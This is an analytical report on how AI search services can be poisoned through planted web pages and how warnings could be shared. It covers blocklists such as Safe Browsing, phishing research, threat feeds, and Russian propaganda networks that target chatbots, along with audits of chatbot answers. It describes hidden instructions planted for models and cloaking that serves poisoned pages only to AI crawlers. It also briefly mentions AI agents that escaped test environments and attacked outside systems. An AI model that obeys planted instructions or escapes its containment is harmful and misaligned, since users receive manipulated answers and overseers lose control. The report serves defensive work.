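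ANCHOR-CI could still be a place to work out what the AI-ISAC should do. Andersen said in February that the new framework would let CISA set up groups on particular topics and bring in companies that had no clear place under CIPAC. Both changes would make it easier to convene AI search companies. But the councils give advice and hold discussions, whereas a warning about a planted page needs to arrive within hours or days.

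### Whether AI needs its own centre

The main published case against a new centre comes from the IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for information technology companies. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* calls AI one of many tools that attackers use and points out that phishing and customised malware have no ISACs of their own. It argues that an ISAC should look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. Members of the IT-ISAC already discuss AI threats in its technical committee and interest groups, and the ISACs exchange information through a national council. The government can already send the ISACs any intelligence it has about AI threats.

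The IT-ISAC has a stake in this, since a new centre would compete with it for members and the government's attention. Its practical argument is still good, because it has staff, rules and secure channels, while the AI-ISAC had none that were publicly visible more than 16 months after the government proposed it.

Supporters of a new centre argue that AI security concerns every sector and that AI developers need a formal route for warning the government, which can then alert banks, hospitals and power companies. Andersen, the official in charge, said that the government wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not later feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group". He took the IT-ISAC's objection seriously, telling the conference that the government did not want to copy what private groups were already doing.

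Both sides have critical infrastructure in mind, but much of the known source poisoning targets shoppers and patients. Three examples show how much this mismatch matters.

Suppose somebody plants pages with a false customer-service number for a bank, and AI assistants start giving that number to customers. The existing centres could help a lot here. The bank knows its own number, wants the false one removed, and can warn other banks through FS-ISAC. But the banks cannot change what an assistant says, so the warning has to reach the AI search companies. A centre with AI developers as members would be the obvious place to send it.

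It is less clear which centre should handle the false cure for coeliac disease. Health-ISAC's members include people who could immediately tell that the claim is wrong, but the centre exists to protect health organisations from attack, and the recipe website is not an attack on any of them. An AI-ISAC would include the companies that can stop repeating the claim, but it might lack anyone with the medical knowledge to judge it.

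The invented Apollo-9 wristband falls outside both proposals because no bank, hospital or utility suffers if an assistant recommends it. As a consumer protection agency, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most obvious interest, but the Action Plan did not include it among the three bodies responsible for the AI-ISAC.

The IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing is therefore weaker than it looks. Banks are among the main targets of phishing, so their existing centre already has the right members, and browsers and email services also have shared blocklists of phishing pages. The companies that can act against source poisoning are AI search services and publishing platforms. Bringing them all into an existing centre would work as well as founding a new one, and an interest group inside the IT-ISAC could probably start sooner. A new centre would be worth the wait only if it also brought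 in publishing platforms and people who can recognise false claims, such as consumer agencies and patients' groups, and the plan's wording gives no reason to expect that.

Companies are building their own cross-sector groups. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* describes a private alliance of nearly 50 companies that added chief executives from six more sectors, including healthcare and food, in November 2026. The alliance exchanges information with the ISACs and has published advice on AI-driven attacks. This supports the IT-ISAC's claim that sectors can cooperate without a new government centre. But the alliance works on keeping payments, communications and other essential services running, so it also overlooks consumer deception.

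### The White House accord and the task force

In late September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet that relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes it as non-binding. The signatories endorsed independent auditors, safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and measures against unintended behaviour by AI models. Shorouk does not report any obligation for companies to share threat information with each other, or mention false pages written by marketing firms among the dangers.

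Trump also created an AI task force, which took up incident reporting after several AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. In October the task force told developers to report and deal with security incidents or face unspecified consequences. At its meeting on 12 November it talked more about incentives. Emil Michael, the vice chair and a senior Pentagon official, reported progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The members also discussed how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

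An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. If agencies agree, companies may be more willing to report break-ins to the government. The request would do little to help a company that wants to warn a rival about a poisoned page. That company would worry more about an antitrust claim or a lawsuit from the page's owner, and an agency's promise of leniency would not stop a private lawsuit.

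None of this had created a legal duty by mid-November. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting and that the task force had not said whether new rules would follow. The standards Michael is working on might eventually cover poisoned sources if developers agreed to treat a harmful false answer as a safety incident, but so far the public discussion has been about runaway agents and attacks on infrastructure. The June executive order also provides for government testing of advanced models before release, but these tests cannot find a page that somebody plants afterwards.

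The task force has also been working without CISA, the agency that knows most about sharing information. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the group, and that experts think its absence could make it hard for the task force to work with infrastructure companies. CISA wrote the playbook, manages ANCHOR-CI and helps to run Gold Eagle, and its parent department is supposed to lead the AI-ISAC. If the task force designs its reporting standards separately, AI companies could have another federal channel alongside the JCDC and Gold Eagle, but still no agreed place to report a false page.

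## Shared blocklists of phishing and malware pages

Web browsers already share a list of hostile pages. In 2006 Google started Safe Browsing, which lists websites that spread malicious software (malware) or trick people into giving away their passwords (phishing), and Google shares the technology with other browsers. Ballard (2013), in *Transparency Report*, put Safe Browsing's reach at about 1 billion users, and Google (2024) said it covered more than 5 billion devices by March 2024. A register of poisoned pages could copy much of this system. The hardest part to copy is checking that a page is hostile, because a planted review usually doesn't imitate an organisation that could disown it, as a phishing page does.

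### One page in Safe Browsing

Google scans its web index every day for unsafe sites. According to its *Safe Browsing FAQs*, Google opens suspected malware sites in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to see whether the machine gets infected. A phishing page, such as a copy of a bank's login page on a domain criminals have registered, doesn't infect anything, so Google uses statistical models to identify phishing. The public can also report pages. Google adds an unsafe site to its list within minutes of detecting it, and the entry takes half an hour on average to appear outside the company.

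The list stores each address as a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the address. Google calculates a 32-byte hash for each entry, and browsers store only the first 4 bytes. When a customer of the bank clicks on a link to the fake page, the browser hashes several parts of the address, such as the whole domain and the folder, as well as the full address. One entry can therefore cover a single page or everything on the domain.

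Google's *Local List Mode* describes the simpler way to look up a page. The browser compares the first 4 bytes of each hash with the list on the device and opens the page if nothing matches. A match may be a coincidence, because 4 bytes allow only about 4.3 billion values. With a million entries on the list, about one harmless expression in 4,300 would match by chance. To check a match, the browser sends the 4 bytes to Google, which returns the full hashes on its list that begin with them. The user sees a warning only if one of these matches a full hash computed by the browser.

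By 2024 this method was too slow, because Chrome updated its stored list every 30 to 60 minutes and most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes. Even if Google listed a page as soon as it went up, and the page lasted 10 minutes, a browser that updated every 30 minutes would have the entry in time for only about one in six visits. With hourly updates, it would be about one in twelve. Both figures assume that visits and updates are evenly spread.

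Chrome now checks unfamiliar addresses against the list on Google's server. Google's *Real Time Mode* describes the procedure. The browser first looks for the address in a stored collection of probably harmless sites. If the address is there, the browser checks it against the local list. Otherwise, it sends the 4-byte codes to the server, and uses the local list if the server doesn't answer. A separate company, Fastly, relays these requests so that Google doesn't see the user's network address. Fastly sees that address but not the codes.

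The server's answers expire, with separate time limits set by Google for treating a hash as unsafe and a code as harmless. Google also rechecks listed sites periodically. An owner who has cleaned up a hacked site can request a review, and if a new scan finds nothing, Google typically removes the entry within 24 hours. Owners of sites that repeatedly switch between good and bad behaviour cannot request reviews for 30 days. Google says it has had very few false positives, but the FAQs give no rate.

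An AI search company could use a simpler system, because it can remove a page from its own index without sending a list to billions of devices. It would usually also have more time to act, because the planted articles in Liu and colleagues' main experiment took a day or more to appear in answers.

The 4-byte lookup might still be useful between competitors, because a small company could check a page against a shared register without telling the register's operator exactly which page its assistant was reading. Hashing the entries would not stop a GEO vendor with access from looking up its own articles. A hash also identifies an address rather than a claim, so the same article on another platform would pass the check.

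Listing whole domains would catch more copies. In January 2008 Google merged the phishing hosts that shared a domain into single entries, and the list shrank from 206,000 sites to 13,000. Domain-wide entries suit only domains that the attackers own.

Appeals would work well when a moderator has deleted a planted comment, because a new scan would find the page clean, but badly when the publisher stands by the disputed claim, because the scan would find the same text.

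### Cloaking

Some hostile sites show inspectors a harmless page, a trick called cloaking. The server checks the network address, location and browser name that come with each request. If these suggest a security scanner, it might send a recipe page, while a bank customer who followed the link in a phishing email gets the fake login form.

Google gives cloaking, in which a site hides its behaviour from Google's scanners, as one reason to use Chrome's optional Enhanced mode. The standard mode protects people only from sites that Safe Browsing has already confirmed as unsafe. In Enhanced mode, users share more security data with Google, and machine learning models use it to catch new or cloaked sites.

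In AI search, a site could do the reverse, showing people an ordinary page and sending the poisoned version only to AI crawlers, many of which identify themselves by name. The affected AI company would have evidence in the copy its crawler saved. But anyone who checked the company's warning in an ordinary browser would see nothing wrong and might dismiss it as a false positive. Another AI company might also dismiss it if the site targeted only one crawler.

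A warning about such a page should therefore include the saved copy, the time it was fetched, and the name of the crawler that fetched it. The recipient can fetch the page twice, once with its own crawler and once as an ordinary visitor, and compare the results. A difference doesn't prove poisoning, because honest sites also vary their pages by country or show search engines text that is otherwise only for subscribers.

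Cloaking requires control of the server, which vendors don't have when they post on Sohu or comment on Reddit, so it is mainly a threat on attackers' own websites and on sites they have hacked.

### Take-down companies that kept their lists private

Banks often hire specialist companies to find phishing pages and get them taken down. In 2008 these companies did not share their lists with one another. In *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) analysed six months of lists from several sources, including two take-down companies that they called A and B. Because they had both companies' lists, they could see which sites each had missed. They also monitored every site until it disappeared.

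When a company found a phishing page that imitated another company's client bank, it had no contract to remove the page, and the company hired by the bank didn't know the page existed. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that such sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late. Tyler Moore later told Harvard Magazine, in *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, that the contracted company did not know about more than a third of the pages imitating banks.

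*Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (Clayton, 2008) gives figures for one bank that had hired company A. The company never learned of 1,215 ordinary phishing sites that imitated the bank, about half of those in the data. These sites stayed up for an average of 254 hours but a median of 40, so a minority of very long-lived sites raised the average. Average site lifetimes show that a brand owner that supplied its own list had a similar problem.

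| Where criminals hosted the site | Sites the brand owner knew about | Sites it did not know about |
|---|---|---|
| Free web hosting | 4.3 hours | 114.7 hours |
| Hacked computers | 3.5 hours | 103.8 hours |

Moore and Clayton estimated that the delay caused by not sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, though this is not the amount banks actually lost. They used a rough model of how many visitors a phishing site deceives. They had found more than 700 phishing sites with publicly readable visitor statistics, and had checked how many of the details visitors typed in looked genuine.

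Clayton estimated that over six months sharing would have reduced exposure by $163 million for company A's clients and $3.5 million for company B's. He suggests the difference arose because A's clients were bigger banks, for which a company misses a larger share of the phishing sites, and that B may also have had a better list.

The comparison was observational, so the sites that a company missed may also have been harder to remove, which would exaggerate the benefit of sharing. But the brand owner's figures still show a gap of about 100 hours between sites with the same kind of hosting.

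The finding applies best to sharing with publishing platforms. An AI search company that discovers a planted Reddit comment is in A's position, because it knows about the comment but cannot delete it. Reddit is in B's position if nobody tells it about the comment. The finding applies less well to sharing between AI search companies, because they mostly cite different pages on ordinary questions.

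Attackers can also exploit divided responsibility. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes the "rock-phish" gang, which kept about 20 fake bank sites on one hidden server and reached them through hacked computers. The companies that registered its domains saw only harmless-looking names, and the owners of the hacked computers saw no bank pages. The gang's domains lasted 94.7 hours on average in early 2007, compared with 61.7 hours for ordinary phishing sites. A GEO campaign that spreads its articles over several platforms has a similar advantage, because each platform sees only a few ordinary-looking posts.

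Removing a page late is still worthwhile. Moore, Clayton and Stern found in *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* that criminals send most of the spam for a phishing site around the time it appears. But some campaigns persist, and the researchers write in a passage quoted by Threatpost that this evidence made them more confident in their estimate of the harm. Late warnings may be even more useful in AI search, where a page can keep influencing answers without further effort by the attacker.

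Take-down companies objected to sharing. Eric Olson of Cyveillance argued in a comment on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that weaker companies would get data that stronger ones had paid to collect, and that the stronger ones would then leave the business. Moore answered in the post *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* by proposing a members' club. A trusted third party would pool the lists and record who had submitted each address first. If company A supplied 200 sites that company B had missed, and B supplied 100 that A had missed, B would pay A a finder's fee for the difference of 100 sites. The organiser could add a few fake addresses to catch members who copied entries and claimed to have found them.

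One reader pointed out that the plan did nothing to discourage members from submitting large numbers of untested addresses. This would be a bigger problem with poisoned pages. An auditor can usually establish whether an address hosted a fake bank website, but members could argue indefinitely over whether someone should be paid for reporting a flattering article.

### Overlap, delays and errors in threat feeds

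Companies can now subscribe to many feeds of indicators, some free and some paid. Two studies compared what these feeds contain. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) used data collected every hour from free and paid sources, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined services that cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Vendors do not let customers pass on this data, so one of the researchers worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of the services.

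| | Li and colleagues | Bouwman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | 47 of network addresses and 8 of malicious files | 2 leading paid services and 4 free feeds |
| Overlap | In four of six threat categories, over 97% of addresses were in only one feed. In the other two, 73% and 88% were. | For 22 attacker groups that both paid services tracked, 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators were in both |
| Delay | No feed was clearly faster than another in direct comparisons | More than a month on average between the two paid services, based on 16 and 28 indicators |
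| How the researchers judged accuracy | Looked for addresses that could not belong in a feed | Asked 14 professional users, who relied on informal impressions |

Strict matching does not fully explain the low overlap, because Bouwman and colleagues counted an indicator as shared even if the second service listed it almost a year later. But the month's delay is based on very few cases and excludes indicators that never reached the second service.

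Nobody has a complete list of what is malicious, so Li and colleagues could only set an upper limit on the feeds' accuracy. They compiled addresses that a feed should not contain, such as those of consistently popular websites and of content delivery networks, which serve many sites from the same computers. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed at least one address of a popular website. One paid malware feed listed 3,489 addresses of delivery networks. Some of these may have carried malware, but a company that blocked them would also have cut off legitimate sites.

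A register of poisoned pages could use the same test. Before sending out an entry, the hub could compare it with a list of pages that members have already checked, such as drug regulators' advice or manufacturers' safety notices. This would catch gross errors but would not prove that the remaining entries were correct.

The overlap figures need more careful interpretation because they cover network addresses and files, not web pages, and describe what defenders found rather than what their customers were exposed to. If two feeds have little in common, subscribing to both may protect a bank much better, because criminals could direct its staff to any of the listed addresses. By contrast, low overlap between the sources that AI search services use makes one service's warnings less relevant to another.

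The users whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed did not mind that paid feeds were small. They cared less about what the feeds missed than about getting well-selected information, which saved their analysts' time. An AI search company would probably also prefer a few well-documented warnings to a large, noisy feed.

There is still little evidence about how many attacks such data stops. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, a later study of STIX-format indicators by Jin, Kim and colleagues, notes that few studies have examined how well such data works against attacks. Moore and Clayton's work remains unusually useful because it measured how long people were exposed to the pages, as well as how many entries each list had.

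### The Global Signal Exchange

The Global Signal Exchange collects web addresses, email addresses and other indicators of scams from different industries. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance developed it with the DNS Research Federation. In *Confronting scams at scale*, the exchange's founders, Taylor and Taylor (2026), describe it as the first independent clearinghouse for such signals across sectors.

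The Global Signal Exchange combines its members' data on scams and passes it on, but does not find scams itself. Members must pass a vetting process, and each decides who receives its data. The exchange grew from 50 million to 135 million signals in three months, according to Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025). Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Internet's Top Scambaiter Kitboga Joins Global Signal Exchange* reports that one member, Seraph Secure, agreed to share a database of thousands of technical support scams. Its founder, Kitboga, is known for wasting scammers' time on camera. The announcement also mentions 8.5 billion data points, but these may not be the same as signals, so the figure is not evidence of growth from 135 million.

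The most specific claim about its effect is in the title of a promotional article, New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions*, which works out to about 575 disruptions per address. Nobody has independently verified the number, and a disruption doesn't necessarily prevent a scam, because a criminal can replace a blocked account. If the number is even roughly right, it is a reason to share what connects the pages in a campaign, such as the account behind them, as well as the pages themselves.

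The exchange could be a suitable place to report poisoned pages that are ordinary scams, such as a page that gives a false support number for a bank or a shop that takes money for a wristband that does not exist. Articles that exaggerate the merits of a real wristband would probably fall outside its purpose.

### Which poisoned pages resemble phishing

A bank can confirm that a login page is not its own without anyone deciding whether the text on the page is true. It also has a strong interest in doing so and pays for the removal. Some poisoned pages have a similar victim who can identify them, but many do not. The table gives a judgement of how well each kind of poisoned page could suit a blocklist.

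| Page | Who could confirm the problem | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| False support number for a bank | The bank | Block |
| Hidden instructions to the model | Anyone with the copy that the crawler received | Block, or remove the instructions |
| False cure for a disease | Doctors or a drug regulator | Block for medical questions |
| Invented product | Someone who checks company registers and asks the seller for proof | Lower its weight, then block once confirmed |
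| Paid praise for a real product | Perhaps only the vendor or the publishing platform | Lower its weight |

Even phishing can be hard to verify by vote. *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (Moore, 2008) describes PhishTank, a public list whose volunteers submit suspicious addresses and vote on whether each one is phishing. Moore wrote on his blog that voting made the list slow and seemed especially vulnerable to manipulation, although he had not seen intentionally malicious votes. A former contributor complained there that a single genuine link could convince some volunteers that an obvious phish was harmless. A public vote on product reviews would be even easier to manipulate, because GEO vendors already control large numbers of accounts.

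### Blocking a page or lowering its weight

A browser can only open a page, refuse to open it or warn the user. AI search can also keep the page among its candidates but give it less weight. If the warning about a page is right, blocking is more reliable because the poisoned text never reaches the model, but lowering the weight does less damage if the warning is wrong.

The choice between blocking a page and lowering its weight depends on how strong the evidence is that the page is poisoned. Let *p* be the probability that it is poisoned, *H* the harm from using it if it is, and *V* the value of using it if it is honest. Blocking prevents all the harm but loses all the value, so its expected benefit is *pH* − (1 − *p*)*V*. Suppose, for illustration, that lowering the page's weight prevents 60 percent of the harm and loses only 20 percent of the value, because other pages contain most of the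 same honest information. Its expected benefit is then 0.6*pH* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*V*.

| Harm compared with value | Lower the weight if *p* is above | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as perhaps for a restaurant tip | 25% | 67% |
| Ten times as great, as perhaps for a medical claim | 3% | 17% |

The same warning could therefore justify blocking a page about a cure but only lowering the weight of a page about a restaurant. A Safe Browsing entry gives the type of threat, which is enough for a browser because Google has already decided the site is unsafe. An entry in a register of poisoned pages should also give the sender's confidence and the subject of the claim, so each recipient can decide for itself.

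Lowering a poisoned page's weight works only if better pages can replace it. Suppose a service uses the five highest-scoring pages and halves a suspect page's score from 0.9 to 0.45. The page drops out if five others score above 0.45, but if the question is about an invented wristband and the best honest page scores 0.2, the suspect page stays at the top. The service could refuse to rely on a single source, but a vendor can get round this by posting the same claim on several platforms. For invented products, the service would do better to tell users that it has found no independent evidence for the product, then block the pages once somebody confirms that the product is invented.

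## European sharing of evidence on propaganda aimed at chatbots

Safe Browsing lists hostile addresses, while European officials and researchers who study foreign propaganda record whole operations, including the websites, accounts, methods and, if they can establish it, the state responsible. They write many of these records in STIX, the format that security companies already use for malware. No AI developer is publicly known to receive them. Developers have instead corrected individual bad answers after journalists and auditors pointed them out.

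### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and present it as the output of independent outlets. The network targets audiences in more than 80 countries, according to *Talking points*, an investigation by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation.

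Some researchers think the Portal Kombat network is writing for AI. They call the tactic LLM grooming, which means filling the web with propaganda so that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search. The network's huge output would suit that aim, but an automated copying operation would produce as much whatever its aim. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), treats the claim inconsistently in EEAS (2026), its annual report on foreign manipulation. In the foreword, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, presents grooming as a fact, but the analysts' chapter on AI says only that Portal Kombat is "suspected" of it.

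*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found the network's material on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, as well as in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. An AI search service that blocked all 150 of the network's domains could still pick up a claim from a Wikipedia article that cites one of them.

### Project 2026

Better evidence of intent emerged in June 2026. The Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) described 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin disinformation. Under the name Project 2026, the company planned a network of imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and chatbots learn about politics.

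The plans for Germany were the most explicit about AI. According to a document dated 15 January, the operators had already created 200,000 web pages. Each month they were to edit 100 articles for search engines and use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Outsiders cannot train ChatGPT in the technical sense, so this probably meant placing the articles where the platforms would find them.

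For Armenia, the company proposed a copy of Wikipedia that would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The proposal is dated less than two months before the 7 June election. Editors would watch which pages drew the most readers and insert Russian narratives there. The company hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers recognised the content and style, and Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing system had existed. Almost all ran from the same Russian network address.

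But the files do not show that the plan worked. Bloomberg reported no tests of chatbots, and a target of six platforms a month does not show that any of them changed its answers. The SDA also has reason to exaggerate, because it needs Kremlin officials to approve and fund its projects. It claimed 86 million views for one false story, that President Zelensky had bought his mother flats in Dubai. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that a copied Wikipedia can last without enough editors to keep it up to date. That argument is stronger for human readers than for AI search, which can cite a page that hardly anyone visits.

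Some accounts already say the plan has succeeded. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes the campaign as "directly influencing AI outputs". If an AI company loaded that entry into an automated feed, its software would treat the plan as a confirmed attack.

### What the audits measured

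The best-known audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and sells data on false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. They asked about each claim with a neutral question, then with a leading question, and then while posing as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no substantive response in the rest, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

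A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a far lower rate of 5 percent. Maristany de las Casas instead measured whether a chatbot cited a source attributed to the Russian state, regardless of what the answer said. The table also includes two audits, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which NPR carried out with NewsGuard.

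| Audit | Date | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published March 2025 | 10 | 15 Pravda claims, each asked three ways | 34% of 450 answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 22 April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked eight times per chatbot | 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
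| Maristany de las Casas | Published October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15 questions in five languages | 18% of 300 answers cited a Russian state-attributed source |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | More than 28% repetition |
| NPR | Mid-July 2026 | 6 | 15 Russian, Chinese or Iranian claims, each asked two ways | About three-quarters of answers debunked the claim |

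NewsGuard's own rates vary widely. Its first audit, in July 2024, found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 31.75 percent of the time, as the company recounts in Lawfare. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives rates of 18 percent for August 2024 and 35 percent for August 2025. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved so much in one month and then lost all of that improvement, so a different selection of claims probably explains part of the swing.

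### Why the questions matter so much

Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether American laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine, and five about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 such laboratories in Armenia. Another five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. The 96 answers about well-known claims contained no Pravda citations. There were 20 in the 160 answers about the obscure details and 14 in the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions.

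The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, topics that credible sources hardly cover. Many news organisations have investigated the story about Ukraine, so a search returns their reports. Few have written about the claim that there are 13 laboratories in Armenia, so a chatbot that searches for it finds mostly the sites that made it.

The choice of claims does not explain the whole gap between 34 and 5 percent. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13 percent. Wording is another likely reason, because Alyukov and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no, whereas two of NewsGuard's three prompt styles pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. Wording also affected citations in the ISD investigation. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent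 of answers to biased questions, and 24 percent of answers to demands for material supporting a fixed opinion.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the loaded prompts because some real users look for confirmation of what they already believe and others want help spreading falsehoods. This is a fair reason to test such prompts, but the average of the three styles does not estimate what ordinary users see. Estimating that would require data on the questions people actually ask, which AI companies have and outside researchers mostly do not.

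An audit's result can also depend on whether it counts non-responses as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. If the March 2025 audit had counted non-responses as failures, its rate would have been 52 percent instead of 34.

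NPR's audit is the newest of these to cover claims from several countries, and it suggests that the leading chatbots now handle most such questions well. When NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, although they appeared for fewer than half the questions. The chatbots' result can't be compared directly with the 34 percent of March 2025, because NPR left out the prompts from would-be propagandists and counted muddled answers as failures.

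These tests provide little evidence about the audiences that Project 2026 was meant to reach. NPR and Alyukov and colleagues asked questions only in English, and ISD's German questions were about the war in Ukraine in general. ISD's results differed little across five European languages, but in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that chatbots repeated pro-China claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that AI companies may not have enough specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

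### What data voids mean for sharing

Alyukov and colleagues see data voids as an alternative to the grooming theory. They argue that if Pravda were exploiting voids deliberately, it would concentrate on obscure topics instead of copying everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. The researchers also accept that a campaign could target a void or create one, and Liu and colleagues created one with their invented fuel-tank concept. The publisher's intention makes little practical difference to the company whose assistant repeats a false claim.

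The study's data are a better reason to doubt that a list of Pravda addresses would achieve much. Only 4 of the 21 false answers used Pravda links as support. Gemini gave 14 of the false answers and never cited the network. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that did cite it, but most of those 28 didn't endorse the false claim. Chatbots may have read Pravda pages without citing them, but on this evidence the list would have been far more useful to Microsoft than to Google.

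Sharing fact-checks may be more useful than sharing blocklists, which can leave an AI service with nothing to cite in place of the blocked sources. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and that adding fact-checks to the training data can greatly improve their answers.

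### How European analysts record an operation

The EEAS set out its approach to what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in EEAS (2023), subtitled "Towards a framework for networked defence". FIMI covers deceptive, coordinated behaviour by foreign states and their proxies or by non-state groups. Analysts divide each incident into observables, such as posts and videos, and techniques, such as creating a fake news site.

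Analysts usually take the names of propaganda techniques from DISARM, an open catalogue modelled on ATT&CK, the standard list of hacking techniques. Each technique has a code, so analysts in Paris and Vilnius can record the same behaviour in the same way. DISARM also includes a list of countermeasures.

Analysts often cannot prove who is behind an operation. They can still assume that its websites, tools and habits have a common source, and group them into an information manipulation set without naming that source. DFRLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026), the result of a months-long working group, explains how to use these sets to attribute and disrupt operations.

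In 2025 the EEAS recorded 540 incidents involving 10,500 channels and encoded all of them in STIX. It attributed 29 percent of the incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China and left 65 percent unattributed.

The FIMI-ISAC is the first sharing centre devoted to foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Its members are mainly research and civil society groups, including Debunk.org in Lithuania and EU DisinfoLab in Brussels, and no AI developer is publicly known to have joined. The EEAS, which is trying to build a "defender community", describes the centre as the body that facilitates it. The member groups have plenty of evidence but little power to act on it compared with a bank that belongs to FS-ISAC, because they run neither the platforms nor the AI services.

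Small groups may also struggle with the technology. EDMO BELUX (2025), from the Belgian and Luxembourg hub of Europe's network of fact-checkers and researchers, assessed OpenCTI, a platform where organisations can exchange STIX records. It found that users need to understand threat analysis and STIX, and that the platform lacks built-in categories for disinformation.

### From a copied Wikipedia to a shared record

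Bloomberg's reporters found three websites with Armenian content copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia: spyurk.cyou, sevan.info and khachkar.info. There is no known public STIX record of these sites, but the published details are enough to show how an analyst could write one.

| What Bloomberg found | Entry in the record | Use for an AI search company |
|---|---|---|
| Three domains registered in January at one network address | Domains, address and dates | Remove the sites from its index |
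| A page on the Armenian diaspora without Wikipedia's references to the end of the Soviet Union | Saved copy, plus DISARM codes for the techniques | Look for other altered copies of Wikipedia |
| News sites run by SNG-Media, a group working with the SDA, credit images to spyurk.cyou | A link between the two groups of sites | Check the news sites as well |
| The SDA wanted Turkish hosting, and the host of spyurk.cyou has an office in Turkey | Possible attribution to the SDA, with a level of confidence | Decide how much weight to give the attribution |
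| The provider suspended the sites on 9 June | End date | Delete any stored copies |

The SDA's proposal is dated 14 April, about three months after someone registered the sites, so they cannot simply be the result of it. Attributing them to the company therefore needs care. An information manipulation set would let the analyst group the sites now and add the company's name later if better evidence appeared.

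Timing is a more serious problem. The provider suspended the sites two days after the election, and Bloomberg published its story on 24 June. A record based on that story would have come too late to protect Armenian voters, though it could still have helped a service find stored copies or similar sites.

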